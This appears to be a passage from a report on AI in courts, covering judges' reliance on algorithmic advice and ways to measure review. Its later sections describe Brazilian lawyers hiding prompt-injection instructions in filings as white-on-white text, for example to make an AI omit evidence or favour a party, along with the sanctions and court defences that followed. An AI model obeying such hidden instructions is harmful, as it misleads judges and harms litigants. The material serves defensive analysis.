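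Judges may also follow advice without believing it. Kentucky judges could already see each defendant's risk level when a June 2011 policy added a recommendation against money bail for people at low or moderate risk. The risk calculation did not change. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, estimates that the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in borderline cases. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people with minor charges and no risk factors, about whom judges could learn hardly anything new from the score.

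Albright's explanation is that a recommendation lets the judge share the blame if a released defendant commits a crime. Public pressure can also lead judges to follow recommendations more often. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024) that judges up for re-election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote, and that misconduct rates barely changed. A judge who signs a draft from a court-approved tool may also feel protected from blame, unless the court makes clear that the judge remains responsible for errors.

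Software's advice can still help some defendants. In Virginia, software recommended alternatives to jail for low-risk offenders, and judges who used it imposed markedly less jail time. But they also appeared to discriminate against Black offenders, according to Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders*, which covers more than 50,000 convictions.

### How far do these results apply to drafts?

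The review *Man and machine* (2026) finds at most a modest effect of risk tools on judges and no sign of over-reliance. That result is reassuring about risk scores, but probably less so about drafting tools.

One reason is that rejecting a draft takes longer than rejecting a score. A bail judge can ignore a score and announce a different decision in the same few minutes, but a judge who rejects a draft has to write another one or ask for it, which may take an hour. Bail judges also decide from a short report or file that they can read in full, while a case summary is meant to spare the judge from reading the whole file. A judge who hasn't read the file has little basis for an independent opinion. However, judges can check for many of the errors in a draft on the day, for example by looking up a precedent, whereas they can't yet check a prediction about whether a defendant will offend next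 month.

Some judges decide first and draft afterwards, the order that Shenzhen describes. Minnesota Lawyer (2026) reports that Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, sometimes does so in areas of law he knows well. Deciding first protects a judge from anchoring on the machine's proposed outcome, but not from missing errors in the text, such as a wrong date. Rodriguez also co-authored a survey of 112 US federal judges, in which more than 60 percent had used an AI tool at least once in their judicial work.

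### Law students with a cited assistant

A 2026 experiment in Los Angeles tested something closer to reviewing a draft. When a company sues over a debt and the debtor doesn't respond, the court can grant a default judgment. Only 6 percent of defendants in Los Angeles debt collection cases respond, so defendants rarely point out errors, as with Estonia's payment orders. Unlike the Estonian court, the Los Angeles court receives the evidence, and its staff attorneys check it against more than a dozen legal requirements.

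The attorneys have about four minutes per case, and a file has about 55 pages. For *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), trained law students rechecked 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. At least three students checked each case, taking 14 minutes on average. They found that 4 percent of the cases had defects that should have prevented any judgment, 10 percent had defects that should have reduced the sum awarded, and 32 percent needed amended papers before judgment. In a random sample of 92 requests, 6 had defects serious enough for rejection, but the court rejected none. The court made these decisions without AI, so a fair test of AI-assisted review has to compare it with hurried human review rather than perfect review.

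Worledge and colleagues then built an assistant with the court's judges and attorneys. For each requirement, it recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and quotes the passages it relied on. They trained 66 other law students for 80 minutes and randomly assigned them to work with or without the assistant. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case. The table covers 204 reviews in each group.

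| Correct response to the defect | Defective files | Caught without AI | Caught with AI | Sound files wrongly faulted without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject the request | 11 | 8 | 9 | 18% | 9% |
| Reduce the sum | 18 | 11 | 17 | 7% | 9% |
| Require amended papers | 44 | 38 | 39 | 31% | 18% |

Students with the assistant were about 26 percent faster and 5 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement. But the table shows that most of the gain in accuracy came from catching excessive sums and raising fewer false alarms. Students with the assistant caught only one more of the most serious defects than those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

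The students showed automation bias by accepting some wrong recommendations on points that unaided students got right. But they caught most of the assistant's mistakes and gained more from its correct advice than they lost from its errors. On most requirements, students with the assistant were also slightly more accurate than the assistant alone, though this difference may be due to chance.

The experiment doesn't prove that court attorneys, who have more experience but less time, would do as well. The students also worked from a checklist, which the court's standard procedure lacks, and even those without AI rejected more bad requests than the court had. A checklist and a few more minutes per file might therefore be worth trying before introducing any software.

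The Pakistani trial of JudgeGPT tested working judges, but it wasn't designed to measure how many errors they catch. Mehmood and colleagues classified the judges' prompts and found that in nearly 60 percent, judges asked for explanations of law or procedure. In about a fifth, they asked for text after reaching a conclusion. In another fifth, they delegated substantive work, such as assessing what the right decision was or writing the reasoning without much input. Checking the output matters most for this last group. The slight fall in appeals offers limited reassurance about this delegated work, because it will take years to learn how often higher courts reverse the rulings.

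### What happens when the workload rises

A court that adopts drafting tools usually wants more rulings from the same judges. In an invented example, a judge has 160 hours a month to review draft rulings, including routine orders, and 4 percent of the drafts contain a serious error.

| | 500 rulings a month | 750 rulings a month |
|---|---|---|
| Time for each | 19 minutes | 13 minutes |
| Drafts with an error | 20 | 30 |
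| Share of errors the judge catches | three quarters | half |
| Rulings issued with an error | 5 | 15 |

Output rises by half and the number of wrong rulings triples. If the judge still caught three quarters of the errors at the faster pace, wrong rulings would rise only from 5 to 7 or 8, in line with output. Most of the increase comes from the lower catch rate, which no court's productivity figures include.

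Better software could compensate for the higher volume and the lower catch rate. The judge would again issue 5 wrong rulings if only 1.3 percent of drafts contained an error. Models are improving quickly, so this may be realistic, but a court can't tell whether wrong rulings have fallen to that level without measuring both how many drafts contain errors and how many of those errors judges catch. Judges might also become less alert to errors as they become rarer.

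### How to find out whether review works

Links to sources are the easiest aid to introduce. The Los Angeles assistant extracts quotations and discards any it can't find in the original file before the model writes its recommendation. This prevents invented quotations, but a judge who checks a genuine quotation on page 12 can still miss a contradiction on page 40. JudgeGPT's footnotes also link to the underlying ruling or statute, though the trial's results don't appear to include how often judges opened them. The form of help also matters. Worledge and colleagues cite an experiment with 206 law students in which AI highlighting cut the time for a task by 30 percent without a measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality.

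Courts can also record what the reviewer does. The share of words a judge edits is a poor measure by itself, as an earlier section explained, but it is more useful alongside the judge's preliminary decision and a record of which documents the judge opened. *Triage Score* (2026) describes a trial of the Public Safety Assessment in four Utah counties, where judges decided from files in an online system, so the researchers could observe everything the judges had seen. No results from Kerala's verification records appear to be public. Superiors could also use such records to pressure individual judges, but a court could reduce that risk by reporting only totals for groups of judges.

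To directly measure how often judges catch errors, a court can insert a known mistake, such as a wrong date, into some drafts and count how many the judges correct. The system must reveal and remove each planted error before anyone can issue the ruling. If judges catch 75 of 100 planted errors, the true catch rate for errors of that kind is probably between 67 and 83 percent. If they catch 15 of 20, the range is about 56 to 94 percent, which is too wide to compare individual judges.

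Researchers already use this method outside courts. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) describes a laboratory study that inserted plausible falsehoods into a model's answers and measured how much they influenced the work users handed in. None of the courts described so far is known to have tried the method. Some judges do something similar informally, though their checks test the tool rather than the person reviewing its output. Schlegel, in *When the Tool Shapes the Thinking*, advises judges to try AI first on issues where they already know the answer. Rodriguez had an AI tool draft findings in a case after releasing a 130-page version written without it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judges' AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts*.

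Planted errors might also make people more careful. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) reports a survey of 380 Indian law students. Those who had met fabricated citations several times rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for those who had met none. But students who check more also find more fabrications, so the survey can't show which came first. A court could test the effect by planting errors for a random half of its judges and later comparing how carefully the two halves check.

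Sampling covers errors that nobody thought to plant. The court gives a second reader some of the same drafts, without the judge's corrections. Suppose the judge finds 30 errors, the second reader finds 24, and 18 are on both lists. The judge caught 18 of the second reader's 24, or 75 percent, which suggests that the drafts contained about 30 / 0.75 = 40 errors. This estimate assumes that the two readers miss errors independently. Both will tend to miss the same subtle errors, so the judge's true catch rate is probably below 75 percent.

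Time limits are the crudest way to make judges check drafts. No court described so far sets a minimum review time, and a judge could easily defeat a timer by leaving the file open. A daily limit on the number of drafts a judge may sign would be harder to evade, but it conflicts with the productivity targets that led courts to buy the tools. The English judiciary's pilots measured how much human checking each kind of output needed, and those measurements are a better basis for a limit than a guess. If, for example, checking a draft properly takes 19 minutes and writing the ruling from scratch takes 25, the tool saves 6 minutes per ruling. A court that plans for larger savings is relying on judges to check less.

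## What happens when a filing contains hidden instructions for the court's AI?

The reviewers in the previous section were looking for honest mistakes, but a party can also cause mistakes on purpose by giving an AI system instructions on how to treat the case, in text that people reading the filing don't normally see. Security specialists call this a form of prompt injection. Since May 2026, Brazilian judges have fined several lawyers for it.

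### Why a language model may obey a party

When a judge asks a drafting tool to summarise the airline case, the tool gives the model one long text containing the court's standing instructions, the judge's request, the petition, the airline's reply and the attachments, in that order. Developers can mark where a document begins and train the model to treat everything after the mark as material to read, not orders to follow. This makes the model more likely to ignore orders in a document, but it may still follow them.

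Ordinary court software has less trouble with hidden instructions. A well-built database stores petitions separately from its commands, so writing "delete this case" in a petition has no effect. Human clerks have no trouble either, because they know that the airline wrote the sentence saying the claim should fail. A language model, however, has to infer from context who is speaking. This is harder in legal files than in most documents because they are full of legitimate requests and orders, such as a passenger's request that the court order a refund or an attached ruling that requires someone to appear. The model can't ignore every sentence that sounds like a command, because the judge wants to know what each side is asking for.

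Software can also read text that people can't see. Sagin, who chairs the AI committee of the Mato Grosso bar, explains in *Quando a petição vira armadilha* that most AI systems extract the characters stored in a file rather than viewing the page as a picture, so the text's colour makes no difference. Sagin adds that newer models resist simple hidden instructions better than older ones, though none is immune. A classifier like VICTOR's can't follow instructions, but invisible words would still count towards its score.

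Suppose the airline's lawyer hides an instruction in a filing telling the model to leave the boarding pass out of any summary, and the model follows it. The judge receives a fluent and otherwise accurate summary. Even a judge who notices the omission may not suspect the airline, because the summary would look the same if the model had missed the boarding pass by accident.

### The Parauapebas case

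The best-documented case began as an ordinary employment claim in Parauapebas, in the northern state of Pará. A worker said he had spent three years in an unregistered job and sued for 842,500.87 reais in severance, overtime, hazard pay and other sums. His employer never filed a defence or came to the hearing. On 12 May 2026 the judge upheld part of the claim but fined the worker's two lawyers because their petition contained instructions for AI in white text on a white background. The instructions were to contest the petition only superficially and leave the documents unchallenged, regardless of any other instructions.

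Accounts differ on who noticed the hidden text. Galileu, the drafting tool used in Brazil's labour courts, found the text, alerted the user and kept it from being processed, according to a statement by the court that developed the tool, translated in AI Incident Database's *Hidden Prompt Injection in Brazilian Labor-Court Petition Reportedly Tried to Manipulate Galileu* (2026). The judge then examined the passage before deciding how to respond. Lerer, in *When Text Became a Weapon*, writes that a clerk made the words visible by changing the font colour. Sagin writes that the court spotted formal anomalies in the document. These accounts are compatible if the software raised the alert and a person then uncovered and read the text. The court that developed Galileu has an interest in giving the software most of the credit, but the other accounts don't contradict its claim that Galileu raised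 the alert.

The judge fined the two lawyers about 84,250 reais, which is 10 percent of the value of the claim and half the legal maximum. They owe it jointly to the federal government. The judge also reported them to the Pará bar and to the regional labour court's inspectorate. According to Sagin, the judge chose the amount of the fine because the conduct was serious and it had to deter others, but the instruction had done no concrete harm, since nobody had written a defence under its influence.

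The judge had to justify fining the lawyers, because Brazil's civil procedure code generally exempts lawyers from this kind of fine and leaves their discipline to the bar. The judge reasoned that only the lawyers could have written the petition, because a worker has neither the technical knowledge nor access to the drafting. The exemption protects lawyers' independence in representing a client, and in the judge's view someone who sabotages the court's systems is no longer representing a client. Sagin finds this argument legally solid. But it lets the judge whose court was the apparent target decide when a lawyer's conduct is bad enough to lose the protection. Leaving the fine to the bar would avoid that problem, though the bar might take much longer.

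### Was the target the court or the employer?

The judge found that the lawyers meant to influence "any AI system used by the opposing party or by the court itself", according to the translation quoted in Zeller's *Brazilian Court Sanctions Lawyers for Prompt Injection in Court Filing*. Many reports describe the case more narrowly, as an attack on the court's AI. OECD's *Lawyers Fined for Attempting to Manipulate Judicial AI System in Pará*, an AI-generated incident summary, names Galileu as the target and doesn't mention the employer.

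The wording of the instruction is better suited to an AI tool used by the employer's side than to the court's. Contesting a petition and challenging documents are the defendant's tasks, and a judge has no reason to ask a drafting tool to do either. The obvious victim would have been a defence lawyer who pasted the petition into a chatbot and asked for a reply. The instruction could still have affected the court's tool, perhaps by making it less critical of the worker's documents, so the judge's finding is reasonable. But the case is weaker evidence of an attempt to manipulate a judge than most headlines suggest.

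The lawyers disagreed publicly with the fine and said they had wanted to protect their client "from AI itself", as Tavares reports in *A tentativa 'invisível' de manipular a Justiça com IA que preocupa tribunais* (2026). The worry is respectable, since litigants in Brazil usually can't find out whether a judge used AI in their case, and a lawyer might well want a person to read the file. However, a lawyer can ask for that openly in the petition. The hidden instruction was also for a weak reply from the other side, not for the AI to stop, and a weak reply would have helped the client whether or not AI was a danger to him.

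The fine did not depend on the instruction's target. The judge held that the lawyers committed the offence when they filed a petition containing the instruction, even if no AI ever read it.

### The cases that followed

More cases became public within weeks. On 19 May, a judge in São Paulo asked a lawyer to explain hidden text in a petition against a bank. The text contained instructions for any AI agent to grant free legal aid and urgent relief and to summon the bank. Tavares reports that the court found the text through supervised use of its own AI tools.

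In Ibirité, in Minas Gerais, the law firm defending Banco BMG found a command on all 20 pages of an opponent's appeal and told the court. The command was meant to make any summary favour the customer over the bank. Opponents can be useful for detection because they read filings closely and have every reason to report what they find. But they need the time and tools to look, and our airline passenger probably has neither.

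In Sousa, in the state of Paraíba, a judge fined a lawyer a total of 32,800 reais, according to PB Agora's *Advogado é multado em quase R$ 33 mil por inserir comandos ocultos* (2026). PB Agora's *Caso inédito* (2026) reports that an appeal judge refused the lawyer's urgent request to suspend the decision. In Rondônia, the bar's leadership suspended a lawyer as a precaution before the bar had formally received the court's report, according to Rondônia Dinâmica's *OAB RO afasta cautelamente advogado investigado por uso de prompt injection* (2026). The suspension was subject to approval by the bar's council.

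In September, Justices Cristiano Zanin and Alexandre de Moraes voted to fine a lawyer who had admitted the tactic, in the Supreme Federal Court's first such case (Macia, 2026, *Zanin e Moraes votam para multar advogado em primeiro caso*). Days later, Moraes fined a different lawyer, who was defending a man accused over the attacks of 8 January 2023 on Brazil's government buildings. That lawyer's filing contained a hidden instruction to refuse commands given to GPT. The court's technical staff found it and classed it as a possible attempt to get around security mechanisms or override the official system's instructions (Pontes, 2026, *Moraes multa em R$ 5 mil advogado que tentou burlar sistema*). Moraes also told the client to comply at once with a non-prosecution agreement he had already accepted, so the order wasn't necessarily a penalty for his lawyer's filing.

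In a murder case at the Superior Court of Justice (STJ), the defence filed a petition that included a request for any AI reading it to interpret it in the defence's favour. RedeTV!'s *Advogado é multado por comando escondido para driblar IA no STF* (2026) reports that the matter went to federal prosecutors and the Paraíba bar.

| Date in 2026 | Court | How it came to light | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
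| 12 May | Labour court, Parauapebas | Galileu's alert, then a check by court staff | Fine of about 84,250 reais; reports to the bar and the inspectorate |
| 19 May | State court, São Paulo | Court's own AI tools, under supervision | Judge asks the lawyer to explain |
| 29 May | State court, Ibirité (Minas Gerais) | Opponent's lawyers | Fine of 8,100 reais |
| June | State court, Rondônia | Court decision; method not stated | Bar suspends the lawyer as a precaution |
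| June | State court, Sousa (Paraíba) | Judge; method not stated | Fines of 32,800 reais; appeal judge declines to suspend them |
| 25 September (reported) | Supreme Federal Court | Not stated | Two justices vote for a fine |
| 30 September | Supreme Federal Court | Court's technical staff | Fine of 5,000 reais; reports to the bar and federal prosecutors |
| 1 November (broadcast) | STJ, murder case | Not stated | Reports to federal prosecutors and the Paraíba bar |
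| 11 November (reported) | STJ, at least 40 filings | Not stated | Not stated for the group |

Brazil's Superior Court of Justice (STJ) found hidden commands in at least 40 filings, according to Bonin (2026) in *STJ encontra comandos ocultos em pelo menos 40 peças processuais*. RedeTV! reports that ten days earlier, the television programme *Fantástico* had counted 83 cases across state courts, the STJ and the Supreme Federal Court.

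### Bad faith, contempt or fraud?

Brazilian law had no rule written for hidden instructions, so judges have applied older ones. In Parauapebas and in Moraes's case, the courts fined the lawyers for an "act against the dignity of justice", which resembles contempt of court. The civil procedure code caps this fine at 20 percent of the value of the claim. Judges can also treat a hidden instruction as bad-faith litigation. The fine for that is at most 10 percent, but the offender may also have to compensate the other side and pay its legal fees. This could be the more useful remedy for a bank that had to search 20 pages for hidden text.

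Court bodies have begun to agree on how to describe hidden commands. In a technical note, CIJMG (2026), a policy centre of the Minas Gerais courts, calls them inherently wilful and a form of procedural fraud, as distinct from careless uses of AI such as filing a brief without checking what a chatbot wrote. The courts of Acre endorsed the note in July, and the title of TJAC's *Adesão à Nota Técnica CIJMG Nº 19/2026* (2026) describes the practice as a new kind of bad-faith litigation. CNJ's *Nota Técnica n. 2635739* (2026) proposes preventive measures to the courts.

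It is less clear whether a hidden instruction is also a crime. Under the penal code, someone who artificially alters the state of a place, thing or person during a case to mislead a judge or an expert commits procedural fraud, which carries three months to two years in prison. Sagin says lawyers disagree about whether hidden text qualifies. A prosecutor would have to show that text in a petition alters the state of a thing, and that someone who tries to mislead the software is trying to mislead the judge. The second seems easier to show, at least where a judge relies on the software's summary.

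### What the lawyers answered

The lawyer in the Supreme Federal Court's first case admitted the tactic and attributed it to "anguish". The Pará lawyers defended their motive. Others denied knowing about the text. The lawyer Moraes fined said a colleague had given him the finished document and that he had only filed it. He has appealed. The São Paulo lawyer's firm said many people work on its filings and that it was investigating where the text came from.

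These denials could be true, even if they are convenient. Law firms reuse templates, so one person could add hidden text that dozens of colleagues then file without seeing it. CIJMG is right that nobody hides an instruction by accident, but the person who signed the petition may not have known about it. The Parauapebas judge dealt with this by holding lawyers responsible for everything they sign. That is a fair basis for a fine, because a lawyer can check a document before filing it. Suspension or prosecution should require some evidence of who inserted the text. Paraíba's bar has already suspended two lawyers while it investigates, according to PB Agora's *Advogados da PB são suspensos por suspeita de tentarem manipular IA* (2026).

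### Are the fines large enough?

The fines range from 5,000 to about 84,250 reais, partly because the largest depends on the value of the claim. How well such a fine deters lawyers depends mostly on the chance of being caught. A lawyer might receive 30 percent of whatever the client wins and risk a fine of 10 percent of the claim. If courts catch one hidden instruction in ten, the expected fine is 1 percent of the claim, and the lawyer gains on average if the instruction raises the client's chance of winning by more than about 3 percentage points. If courts caught every instruction, it would have to raise that chance by more than 33 points.

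This leaves out the risk of suspension, which could be far worse for a lawyer than the fine. It also assumes that lawyers weigh the possible gain against the penalty. Some of these instructions were so crude that the lawyers who wrote them may have copied an idea they had seen online. The publicity about Parauapebas may deter such lawyers more than the size of the fine.

### Why 83 cases don't reveal the number of attempts

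Known cases include only the attempts that somebody detected. If courts detect 80 percent of hidden instructions, 83 known cases mean about 104 attempts, but if they detect 1 percent, there were 8,300. Nobody has published an estimate of the detection rate. The São Paulo petition suggests that the share detected quickly isn't close to 100 percent, because the lawyer filed it in 2025 and the court didn't find the text until May 2026. Crude instructions are also easier to find than careful ones, so the known cases probably make the lawyers who hide instructions look clumsier than they are.

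The counts also depend on where courts look. The STJ opened an internal inquiry on 20 May, and by 12 August it was using its AI machines to analyse prompt injection, according to the STJ's *Ata da Reunião da Comissão de Tecnologia* (2026). If all 40 of its filings are among the 83 cases, the STJ accounts for nearly half of the national total, although it receives less than 2% of the cases that enter Brazil's courts. The overlap is unknown, and the STJ figure counts filings rather than cases. Lawyers may also have more reason to cheat in a last appeal, but a likely explanation for the STJ's high share is that it searched harder than most state courts. The rise in known cases between May and November may also reflect more searching, so it doesn't show that lawyers were hiding more instructions.

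Sagin is more confident that courts will eventually find hidden text. The CNJ's Codex repository held about 3.6 billion court documents as plain text in 2023, and Sagin argues that a future audit could easily search it. A search would probably find many sentences addressed to an AI. But plain text doesn't preserve the colour of the letters, so the auditor would need the original file to learn whether a sentence had been hidden. The search would also find every complaint in which a lawyer quotes an opponent's hidden text.

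A random sample of original filings would give a better estimate, but it would have to be large. If a court checked 10,000 petitions and found no hidden instructions, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. Brazilian courts received roughly 30 million new cases in 2025, so that rate would mean about 9,000 such petitions a year.

The conference paper *Prompt injection em petições e o paradoxo da integridade processual* treats a court's failure to detect hidden instructions as a violation of the CNJ's Resolution 615. Fining lawyers for hiding instructions does not fix a court's failure to detect them.

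### Did a hidden instruction ever change a ruling?

None of the cases in the table is known to have produced a wrong ruling. A hidden instruction can cause one only if a language model processes the filing, the hidden text reaches the model, the model follows it, the judge misses the effect, and the affected point matters to the outcome. In Parauapebas, Galileu blocked the text. Zanin has denied using AI to write votes, according to Macia. If that is true, an instruction aimed at his vote could not have worked.

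These cases are a poor guide to the ones nobody detected. Once somebody finds the text, the judge can put the AI's output aside and read the file again. An instruction succeeds only if nobody notices it in time, so a successful one would be missing from the table or appear there only much later. The outcome of a case doesn't show whether the instruction worked, either. Lerer calls the Parauapebas manipulation entirely useless, and it probably was, but the worker still won part of his claim. If nobody had found the text, that partial win would have looked the same whether or not the AI had obeyed.

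A court that discovers hidden text after a ruling could test whether the text changed the AI tool's output. It could run the same tool on the stored file 20 times with the text and 20 times without it, then compare the summaries or drafts. It needs repeated runs because a language model can give different answers to the same request. If the boarding pass appears in 19 summaries without the hidden text but only 3 with it, the instruction probably worked, and the judge would need to reconsider the evidence. Sagin notes that proof of such an influence could provide grounds to argue that the ruling is void.

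The test requires the original file, the same version of the model and the exact instructions the judge gave. Most courts in the CNJ's 2025 survey didn't report complete logs, so many of them could not repeat what their tools did with a petition filed that year.

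## How do courts protect their AI from manipulated filings, and does it work?

On 9 June 2026, four weeks after the Parauapebas fine, the CNJ's full council unanimously approved a technical note on defending court AI against hidden instructions. The note sets out a detailed sequence of defences but doesn't bind any court. The CNJ addressed it to the courts it supervises "to propose measures", and sent it to them three days later for their information and any action they thought appropriate.

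CNJ's *Nota Técnica 0004183-33.2026.2.00.0000* (2026), the record of the council's decision, supports a larger security programme called Proseg-IA and leaves binding rules for later. The programme's plans include a national survey of weaknesses, a method for security audits, requirements for suppliers, training, a procedure for incidents and talks with the bar. Rodrigo Badaró, the councillor who wrote the opinion, thought that introducing technical standards and training gradually suited a threat that is still developing. The CNJ also feared that courts told to do everything at once would run into technical and budget problems and comply only on paper.

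### Leaks and manipulated behaviour

An attacker can use a filing to try to make a court's AI reveal confidential information or to manipulate how the AI handles the case. The CNJ separates these risks because a filter on the AI's answers works much better against leaks than against manipulation.

A leak might expose a password, a document from a sealed case or the court's standing instructions to the model. The court can list such things in advance, so an ordinary program can search every answer for them before the user sees it. For example, Brazilian taxpayer numbers have 11 digits, so a program can block or flag any answer that contains one. The program applies the same rule every time, regardless of what a petition contains. An answer might get past the filter if the model spells the digits out as words, but the court can add a rule for that too.

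A filter that searches for forbidden words or numbers will usually miss manipulated behaviour. If a hidden sentence in the airline's reply makes the model leave the boarding pass out of its summary, the summary contains nothing for the filter to match. The CNJ accepts that such a summary can look impartial and still be contaminated. To catch the omission, the filter would have to work out what a proper summary of the file contains, and a program that could do that could also write the summary.

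Filters can still stop some crude manipulation. The CNJ suggests blocking or flagging phrases such as "julgo procedente" ("I uphold the claim") in tools that only summarise or sort, because those tools don't need to produce rulings. But such phrases are normal in the output of a drafting tool like Galileu, so the filter is least useful where manipulation could do the most harm.

### One filing, step by step

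Suppose the airline's reply is 12 pages long and the hidden sentence is on page 7, in white letters on a white background. Under the CNJ's recommendations, the court treats the reply as untrusted data from the moment it arrives. It does the same with the passenger's petition, all attachments and any text extracted by character recognition, because it can't know in advance which documents have been manipulated.

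Preferably, a separate program prepares the documents before the AI receives them. It extracts the characters together with their page, size, colour, contrast, position and layer, where this is technically possible. With this information, the program can measure how visible each sentence is. The CNJ doesn't prescribe a formula, but web accessibility standards use this one:

contrast = (L₁ + 0.05) / (L₂ + 0.05)

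L₁ is the brightness of the lighter colour and L₂ the brightness of the darker, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. On a white page, black text scores 21, pale grey text about 1.6 and white text 1. A court that flagged everything below 1.2 would catch the airline's sentence but miss one in a slightly darker grey. Flagging everything below 4.5, the usual accessibility minimum for ordinary text, would also catch many harmless footers and letterheads.

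Some invisible text is legitimate. Software that makes scanned documents searchable often places invisible letters over or behind the picture of the page, so a program that set aside all invisible text would lose the searchable text of the passenger's scanned hotel receipt. The program could instead turn each page into a picture, read it with character recognition and compare the result with the text stored in the file. Words that are in the file but not in the picture are suspect. But even if character recognition reads 99 percent of words correctly, a page of 400 words will produce about four mismatches, so the program should look for several such words in a row.

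Once the program has found the white sentence, it sets that sentence aside and gives the AI only the visible text, marked as a party's document. Withholding the hidden text is the strongest defence in the sequence because a model can't follow an instruction it never receives. It doesn't help against instructions in ordinary black type, so for those the court still depends on the marking and on the model's training.

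The CNJ advises that the program store the suspect sentence, record the page and the reason for setting it aside, and let a person examine it, rather than silently discard it. The policy centre of the Minas Gerais courts, CIJMG, had instead suggested filters that remove hidden text and metadata. Removal protects the model just as well, but without a record the court may never learn of the attempted manipulation. A person can also recognise innocent causes. Melo & Alcântara's *Prompt Injection em Documentos Judiciais* (2026), a law firm's article, points out that the software used to produce a document can accidentally leave hidden content in it.

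The AI now writes its summary in a format the court set in advance. The CNJ proposes fields for the main facts, the claims, the legal grounds, the relevant documents, the disputed points and any uncertainties, preferably with a reference to the supporting page. In a free-form summary, the AI could leave out the boarding pass and nothing would show that it was missing. If the summary has to list documents, a program can compare the list with the attachments and warn the judge that only eight of the nine are listed.

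Page references help a clerk check what the summary contains, such as a claim that there was a storm. They are less useful for finding what it leaves out, because an omitted document has no reference to follow. Comparing the summary with the attachments would reveal missing documents, but not a decisive sentence left out of a document the summary mentions.

The answer then passes through the output filter to the judge or clerk, who reviews it. The CNJ considers this review central but insufficient. It expects review to become a formality without source references, logs and warnings about suspect passages, especially where the workload is high. Training should therefore teach judges and staff to recognise signs of manipulation as well as how to use the tools.

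### Recording the find

The CNJ suggests that when a court's AI system detects a hidden instruction, the court certify this in the case file. The certificate could identify the document, the kind of hidden content, what the system did with it, the time, and the versions of the model and the court's standing instructions. It contains only these facts, and the judge decides whether to fine anyone.

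Without the certificate, the passenger would not know that the airline's reply contained an attempt to manipulate the court's AI. The certificate would also tell both parties that an AI system had processed the case, and which version. Resolution 615 does not require a ruling to mention that AI helped to write it, so litigants could learn more about the court's AI when a filing has been manipulated than when none has.

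After an incident, the court should also preserve enough evidence to reconstruct what happened. The CNJ's list includes:

- the original document and a hash of the relevant passages, which is a short code computed from the text that changes if anyone alters a letter
- the versions of the model and the standing instructions, and the settings used
- the full input and output, and who made the request
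- the filters that reacted, the alerts they produced and the steps taken to contain the problem

With these records, the court could rerun the tool with and without the hidden text, as described in the previous section. The court has to start keeping them before anyone suspects a problem, because if it starts logging only after it finds hidden text, it can't recover the summary a judge read six months earlier.

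If the incident threatens the system's security, the courts' 2021 cybersecurity rules also apply, and the court may have to notify the judiciary's central incident office.

### What should a court do first?

The CNJ groups the measures into three levels of maturity so that courts can introduce them gradually.

| Level | Measures |
|---|---|
| Initial | Document the system's purpose and data sources; declare whether it processes outside documents; human supervision; logs; a policy on confidential data; basic output controls |
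| Recommended | Safe extraction; separation of suspect content; marking of untrusted data; structured answers; links to evidence |
| Advanced | Attacks by a test team; tests that adapt to the defences; additional detection based on meaning; checks of the databases a tool searches; measures of robustness; regular security audits |

The order makes sense because a court can write a policy faster than it can rebuild the way it reads PDFs. But a court at the initial level doesn't yet separate hidden text from visible text, and its output controls work mainly against leaks. The CNJ itself thinks that court security should begin with how the system reads documents, so a court that has completed only the initial measures may have little protection against the airline's white sentence.

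Testing comes last, so a court could also complete the first two levels without knowing whether its defences work. Someone could run a simple test sooner by adding a sentence in white text to copies of ten old filings and checking the summaries, which would take an afternoon. This would be a very weak test, but it would reveal a tool with no protection at all.

The CNJ wants courts to begin with the most exposed systems, which use language models to process outside documents. To identify them, it proposes adding at least 15 fields to Sinapses. They cover:

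- the system's purpose, type of model, use of generative AI, and stage of approval or production
- whether it processes outside documents, uses character recognition, connects to case-management systems, searches a knowledge base or handles confidential data
- whether it has output filters, separation of suspect content, audit trails, human supervision and a way to respond to incidents
- its history of tests against attacks

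Most of these fields show whether a safeguard exists. The test history could show whether it works, but only if courts enter results as well as dates. The note sets no deadline for adding the fields.

Contracts may make some of the recommendations enforceable more quickly. The CNJ wants new contracts for generative AI to require safe extraction, logs, output filters and a plan for incidents. Courts are free to ignore the note, but once a court signs such a contract, its supplier has to comply. For existing contracts, the CNJ prefers gradual changes that don't interrupt essential services.

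### Testing with hostile filings

Under the CNJ's proposal, testers would attack the document-preparation software as well as the model. They would create petitions, PDFs and images with white or tiny text, invisible layers, comments, overlapping objects, text beyond the edge of the page, misleading metadata and active links. They would design some of the images to cause character-recognition errors.

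The testers would also place malicious text in the databases that AI tools search. A document planted in a shared database could affect every case in which the tool retrieves it, whereas a hidden sentence in the airline's reply affects one case. Badaró was similarly concerned that a weakness in one tool can spread to many courts when they share a national platform.

The CNJ warns that very short tests can create a false sense of security, and it recommends repeated tests with varied attacks that adapt to the defences. If a tool blocks 99 percent of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 100 wordings has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one through. Lawyers normally can't see the summary that a judge receives, so they can't easily find out which wording worked on the court's tool. But they can practise on a commercial chatbot, and some courts use the same models.

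Tests should also measure false alarms. Suppose one filing in 10,000 contains a hidden instruction, and a detector catches 95 percent of these but also flags 0.5 percent of clean filings. Out of a million filings, it would find 95 of the 100 hidden instructions and wrongly flag about 5,000 clean filings, so fewer than 2 percent of its alarms would be real. That would be tolerable if a clerk could resolve each alarm in a minute, since all of them would take about 85 hours. It would be much less tolerable if each alarm delayed a case or led to a lawyer being accused of fraud.

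### A protective text to paste into the chat

A federal regional court, TRF5, has produced a cheaper defence called the PSPIJ, a security protocol against prompt injection for legal work. The protocol consists of 11 rules that the user pastes into a chatbot before giving it any documents. It requires no software changes, so a judge can use it with a private subscription, where no court program screens the documents first. TJAC's *Nota Técnica 24/2026* (2026), from the state court of Acre, reproduces the protocol in full.

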